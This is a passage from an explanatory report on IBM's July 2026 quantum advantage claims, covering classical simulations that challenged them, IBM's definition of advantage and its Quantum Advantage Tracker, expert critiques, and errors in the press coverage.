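As of early December 2026, no published paper appears to have reproduced either main result on a classical computer, though challengers can also submit results directly to the tracker.

*Pushing beyond the memory barrier in propagation algorithms with randomization* (Rudolph, Puig and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the memory needed for Pauli propagation. The program randomly thins the list of operators when it becomes too long, and averages the results of many such runs. In a 30-qubit test with at most 100,000 stored operators, this was more accurate than an ordinary calculation that ended with 9.6 million. A reduction of about a hundredfold is small compared with the billion-billion-fold gap that Leviatan and colleagues estimated, but it would let challengers try much larger calculations.

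Rudolph and colleagues also applied the program to another quantum experiment, on a magnet with 64 sites in a square grid. Two of the four researchers, Manuel Rudolph and Zoë Holmes, had worked on the echo study. The results added to existing evidence that error mitigation had over-corrected the quantum data. This finding is a reason to take the possibility of a shared bias seriously, though it doesn't show that either July result is wrong.

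*An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for the out-of-time-order correlator, a quantity closely related to the echo. For small δ, the echo is approximately 1 − δ²C/2, where *C* is one of these correlators. The method works for typical random circuits on a line of qubits, where chaos makes most of the complicated contributions cancel. The echo circuit, however, runs on a two-dimensional lattice and is deliberately only partly chaotic. Liu and colleagues leave the two-dimensional case open.

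## IBM's declaration of quantum advantage and the response to it

"We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, in the press release of 30 July. IBM presented the sampling experiment and the two physics simulations together as evidence for this statement. The sampling experiment was the strongest evidence, but it lost its claim to quantum advantage 15 days later.

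### What the researchers said

In IBM's press release, Gambetta said the team had "demonstrated a quantum computation beyond the practical reach of classical computers" and had established a lower bound on its accuracy. He called this "a new foundation for trusting quantum computers" as they take on larger problems.

His co-authors at the University of Chicago were more careful. Bill Fefferman, an associate professor there, called verification "one of the biggest challenges in firmly establishing experimental quantum advantage". He credited the experiment with "increasing confidence that the quantum computer is solving a computationally hard problem". Soumik Ghosh, a doctoral student in Fefferman's group, said that progress in verification could "unlock practical applications for the next generation of quantum computers". Neither said in the release that classical computers could not do the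 task, so the simulation did not contradict either statement.

In Ars Technica's *Quantum computers outperform classical ones, with results you can trust*, Gambetta explained why classical difficulty matters: "Trusted computing when you can do classical simulations is irrelevant." The August simulation gave outsiders their first chance to test the first circuit's accuracy bound against the output of the hard circuit. Gambetta's standard is therefore too harsh, since it implies that the simulation made the bound irrelevant.

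IBM made its claims in three places, with different degrees of caution:

| | Press release | Blog post | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical difficulty | "classically intractable problem" | "regimes where classical methods fail" | infeasible for current algorithms of the kinds tested |
| Accuracy | "trust that the computation returned accurate results" | "rigorous lower bound" | numerical bound that depends on assumptions about the device |
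| Better classical methods | not mentioned | expected to keep coming | expected to shorten the simulation time |

Gambetta is also an author of the paper, so he put his name to both the most cautious version and the boldest.

The press release and the text of the blog post both omit the bound, 0.284. Readers told only that the results were "accurate" would probably not guess that the certified overlap with the ideal state was so low, though it was remarkably high for a circuit of that size. The press release also criticizes random circuit sampling for needing "strong assumptions about the inner workings of the quantum computer", without mentioning that the new certificate needs assumptions too, though weaker ones.

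The release's evidence that the circuit was hard to simulate classically is that "many leading classical simulation approaches faced prohibitive runtimes". This fairly describes what the team tested, but it doesn't establish that the problem was intractable. The sideways sweep that simulated the circuit used ideas published years earlier and graphics processors already in wide use. Gambetta's statement about the reach of classical computers was therefore probably wrong when he made it.

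In January, before IBM's declaration, a company speaker at the CES technology show said they did not expect "a strong claim or a final goal post", according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM's quantum breakthrough arrives at CES 2026*. Sabrina Maniscalco, the chief executive of Algorithmiq, still held that view in July, when she called quantum advantage "an ongoing process, not a single moment".

### A definition that includes trust

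IBM's definition of quantum advantage comes from *A framework for quantum advantage*, a white paper that it wrote with Pasqal, a quantum computing start-up, and introduced in IBM's *The dawn of quantum advantage* (2025). Olivia Lanes wrote the white paper with colleagues including Gambetta and Ali Javadi-Abhari, another author of the sampling paper. Under this definition, as stated in IBM's later blog post *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a quantum computer must be "faster, more accurate, or more cost-effective than all classical alone methods" at solving some problem, and it must be possible to validate this rigorously.

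Under this definition, a quantum computer that was only twice as fast as its best classical rival, or somewhat cheaper, could qualify if its output could be trusted. In 2019, IBM disputed Google's estimate that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years, concluding that "the goal has not been met", as Fortune (2019) reported. Under IBM's present definition, even a correct estimate of 10,000 years would not have been enough, because the output must also be trustworthy.

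IBM itself argues in the same post that random circuit sampling experiments are not valid examples of quantum advantage because nobody has verified them. This rules out the experiments on the Google, Quantinuum and Chinese machines, and leaves IBM and its partners with fewer competitors for the first accepted demonstration. Requiring verification is still reasonable, since a quantum computer has to give correct answers to outperform a classical one.

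The disagreement is about how much evidence counts as validation. Hangleiter accepts the indirect evidence that the random circuit experiments worked. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who proposed peaked circuits with Zhang, also thinks quantum advantage had already arrived. About two weeks before IBM's announcement, he wrote in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that sampling experiments had passed the point of clearly beating classical computers "about two years ago". (NISQ stands for noisy intermediate-scale quantum, the kind of machine available today.) He considers the difficulty of checking the samples the experiments' main drawback, but not a reason to doubt the advantage.

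Someone could also object that IBM's standard is too low. Hangleiter's *What is next in quantum advantage?*, published on Quantum Frontiers, sets the goal of a scheme that needs few quantum resources and whose output a classical computer can check. IBM's certificate does not meet that goal. IBM's standard thus separates two kinds of evidence that both depend on assumptions about the machine, and the certificate is better than the other kind only in degree.

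Fefferman seems to have a broader view than IBM of what should count as quantum advantage. He told Gizmodo, when discussing a different experiment, that no route to quantum advantage was necessarily better or worse than another.

The word "all" also makes the definition hard to meet, because no research team can test every classical method, including those nobody has thought of yet. IBM addresses this by publishing the problem so that other people can try to solve it classically.

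### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

IBM, Algorithmiq, BlueQubit and the Flatiron Institute in New York helped launch the tracker in November 2025. The founders enter their own results, and IBM writes that contributors serve "as submitters as well as reviewers". The tracker is therefore less independent than it sounds in Algorithmiq's announcement, *Quantum computers model complexity of materials in significant step towards quantum advantage* (2025), which describes it as "overseen by the academic community".

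Anyone can enter a result for a circuit already on the site or for a new one. Quantum and classical results for the same circuit appear in the same table, which lists the method, institution, answer, hardware and running time for each. The table shows seconds on a quantum processor separately from seconds on a classical computer, so a purely classical result has only a classical time.

The evidence required depends on the type of problem. For problems with a known or easily checked answer, the entrant has to produce that answer. For estimates of physical quantities, the Quantum Advantage Tracker requires "mathematically provable confidence intervals". In May 2026, however, it listed entries from IBM and partners for the 49-qubit echo circuit with "N/A" in place of the interval.

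According to PostQuantum, all three July results were listed on the tracker as active candidates that needed further benchmarking, while IBM's press office called them demonstrations. IBM's team entered the first doped Clifford circuit on 9 July and added the revised one on 11 September.

IBM should have been wary of the word "intractable", given the tracker's short history. In October 2025, BlueQubit published results for a peaked circuit that took about two hours on a Quantinuum machine, and estimated that its classical method would need 3.2 million years. In November, IBM Boston ran the same problem with about 4,000 two-qubit gates and seemed to be overtaking BlueQubit's classical methods, but within days IBM's own researchers found a classical method that was faster still.

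Better calibration then allowed IBM Boston to run versions with 5,000 gates in under 12 minutes, compared with an estimated time of almost four months for a classical computer. By February, new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in between a few seconds and an hour. IBM described this in its own blog post as an example of "science working". The estimate of 3.2 million years had been extrapolated from one method, and IBM's estimates for the doped Clifford circuit had the same weakness, although the team had tried more methods.

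### How the invitation was answered

*Live Science* reported in a headline that IBM's scientists had "dared others to prove them wrong", but Abhinav Kandala, an IBM scientist whom Greene interviewed for the article, said only that he expected the "classical back-and-forth" to continue and that "that's how science progresses".

Manabe, Gu and Pan responded with a simulation five weeks after the circuit went on the tracker. IBM's team acknowledged the simulation in a note to the paper, redesigned the circuit with the challengers as co-authors, and responded to the November simulation with a third circuit.

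The team had made these replies much easier by publishing the circuits and all the experimental data, which allowed outsiders to score the output of both circuits. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who doubts that large-scale quantum computing is possible, complains in the comments under Aaronson's post that Google has still not released the error rates of the individual gates in its 2019 experiment. He argues that nobody can repeat Google's calculation of the expected fidelity without them.

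On 26 August, 12 days after the simulation, IBM's press release still described a "classically intractable problem". Neither it nor the University of Chicago's version had a note about the simulation. Companies seldom revise old press releases, but IBM's refers readers to a paper that now reports a different experiment and explains the change only in a note at the end of the main text.

### What outside experts made of it

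Marin Ivezic, a security consultant who once worked at IBM and writes PostQuantum, published the most detailed critique on the day of the announcement. He considered the progress in verification real and called the pairing of an easy circuit with a hard one "clever". He mainly objected that IBM used a single slogan for three results supported by evidence of differing strength. The Chicago paper explicitly claims quantum advantage and supports the claim with theoretical arguments and a certificate. The other two papers report that the classical methods tested were unreliable. He concluded that the "era" was still "a claim awaiting community adjudication".

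Ivezic also relays two comments from *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. Jens Eisert, a physicist at the Free University of Berlin, described quantum advantage as a gradual process of building confidence, with no single threshold to cross. Hangleiter said the papers on the two physics simulations claim only that the results seem hard to simulate, which he considers appropriate.

Hangleiter is independent of the experiment but has ties to its authors. He wrote the theoretical paper on peaked circuits and error correction with Deshpande, Fefferman and Ghosh. Martiel and colleagues also thank him for helpful conversations. He therefore knows the method well, and when he describes its practical advantage as still to be shown, his assessment carries more weight because he is a colleague.

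In July, before the announcement, the philosopher Amit Hagar posted a critical preprint called *The NISQ Trap*, which prompted Aaronson's blog post. Hagar argues that, with one exception, every flagship claim of quantum advantage on noisy machines has failed within 18 months. In each case, he writes, someone reproduced the result classically, found structure that made it easy, or proved a theorem that covered it. He attributes these failures to the kinds of circuit that noisy hardware runs well. Such circuits have low effective depth, strong algebraic structure or connections only between neighbours, and classical algorithms exploit the same features.

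IBM's first two circuits fit this argument well. The first circuit's open line suited the chip, and the second's error checks raised its fidelity, but both features also made the circuits easier to simulate classically.

The argument works less well for random circuits. Aaronson, who dismisses the preprint as "purely polemical", writes that simulating the deep circuits on about 100 qubits at Google and Quantinuum "still seems pretty hopeless with any current classical method". Hagar replied that the evidence for those machines' accuracy is an extrapolation, which is true but separate from his claim that such circuits are easy to simulate. If Aaronson and Hangleiter are right, Gambetta's statement about an era of quantum advantage is true, but mainly because of experiments that IBM's definition excludes.

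### Whether the sampling is useful

The bitstrings that IBM's processor produced have no practical use. Manabe and colleagues write that random circuit sampling is "not intended as an end-user application", and Hangleiter considers the task nearly useless. The task's purpose is to compare quantum hardware, complexity theory and classical simulation under controlled conditions.

IBM has made stronger claims in its marketing about quantum computing in general. In May 2026, the company updated its 2025 blog post to say that its partners' work was proving that "useful quantum is here, now". Ivezic disagrees about the July results. He accepts that the two physics simulations address real scientific questions, but writes that none of the three studies shows a commercially useful speedup over the best classical alternative.

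He also warns security managers not to read the announcement as a step towards breaking encryption. He cites a 2025 estimate that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, would take about 1,400 logical qubits in use at once, billions of non-Clifford operations and close to a million physical qubits. IBM's first circuit had only 468 T gates, which are a type of non-Clifford operation. They required no extra work from IBM's machine, whereas an error-corrected computer usually has to produce each one by a separate, resource-intensive procedure.

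Defenders of such experiments mostly accept that the task is useless but argue that it was worth doing. Aaronson argues that sampling experiments demonstrate as clearly as current hardware allows that quantum speedups are real, so that researchers can turn to more ambitious goals. He compares the present state of the field to the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted only 12 seconds but mattered because they had mostly solved the problem of keeping an aircraft stable. Kandala told Greene that anyone who goes beyond classical computation has to know whether to trust the result, and that this question is "independent of application".

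Kandala's argument is sound, but the restriction on where the T gates can go makes it less clear how much of this solution will carry over to useful work. IBM has released software, Qiskit Paulice, that adds spacetime checks to Clifford circuits. According to PostQuantum, at the end of July the software's documentation still listed support for non-Clifford gates as future work. Ghosh's practical applications therefore depend on further research.

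### The accuracy of the press coverage

Early reports often overstated what the researchers had claimed. Greene wrote in *Live Science* that the experiments showed how quantum computers could perform useful tasks "such as computing chemical reactions", but none of the three experiments involved chemistry. Greene also attributed the test on "five different quantum computers" to the driven-magnet study, but it was part of the echo study. The article did warn that most earlier claims of this kind had been overtaken and that this one might be too.

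TechSpot's *Researchers claim a major quantum computing breakthrough* (2026), published in early August, credited the team in its headline with "proving the answer was correct". A lower bound of 0.284 on the fidelity does not prove this. Ars Technica's headline was equally confident, but its article explained near the beginning that a better classical algorithm might still outperform the quantum computer.

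These articles appeared before the simulation. On 10 September, a table in the trade publication Quantum Computing Report still listed the 70-qubit circuit as "Classically Intractable", almost four weeks after Manabe and colleagues had shown otherwise.

The clearest and most recent error appeared on the technology site GCN on 3 December 2026. In *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, Rojas (2026) claimed that the 70-qubit calculation would take ordinary supercomputers years. "No supercomputer farm could check its work in any reasonable time," he wrote. Manabe and colleagues had checked it in 37 minutes in August. Rojas also dated the calculation to "this fall", although IBM had announced it in July, and called the qubits "error corrected", a mistake that goes back to IBM's press release.
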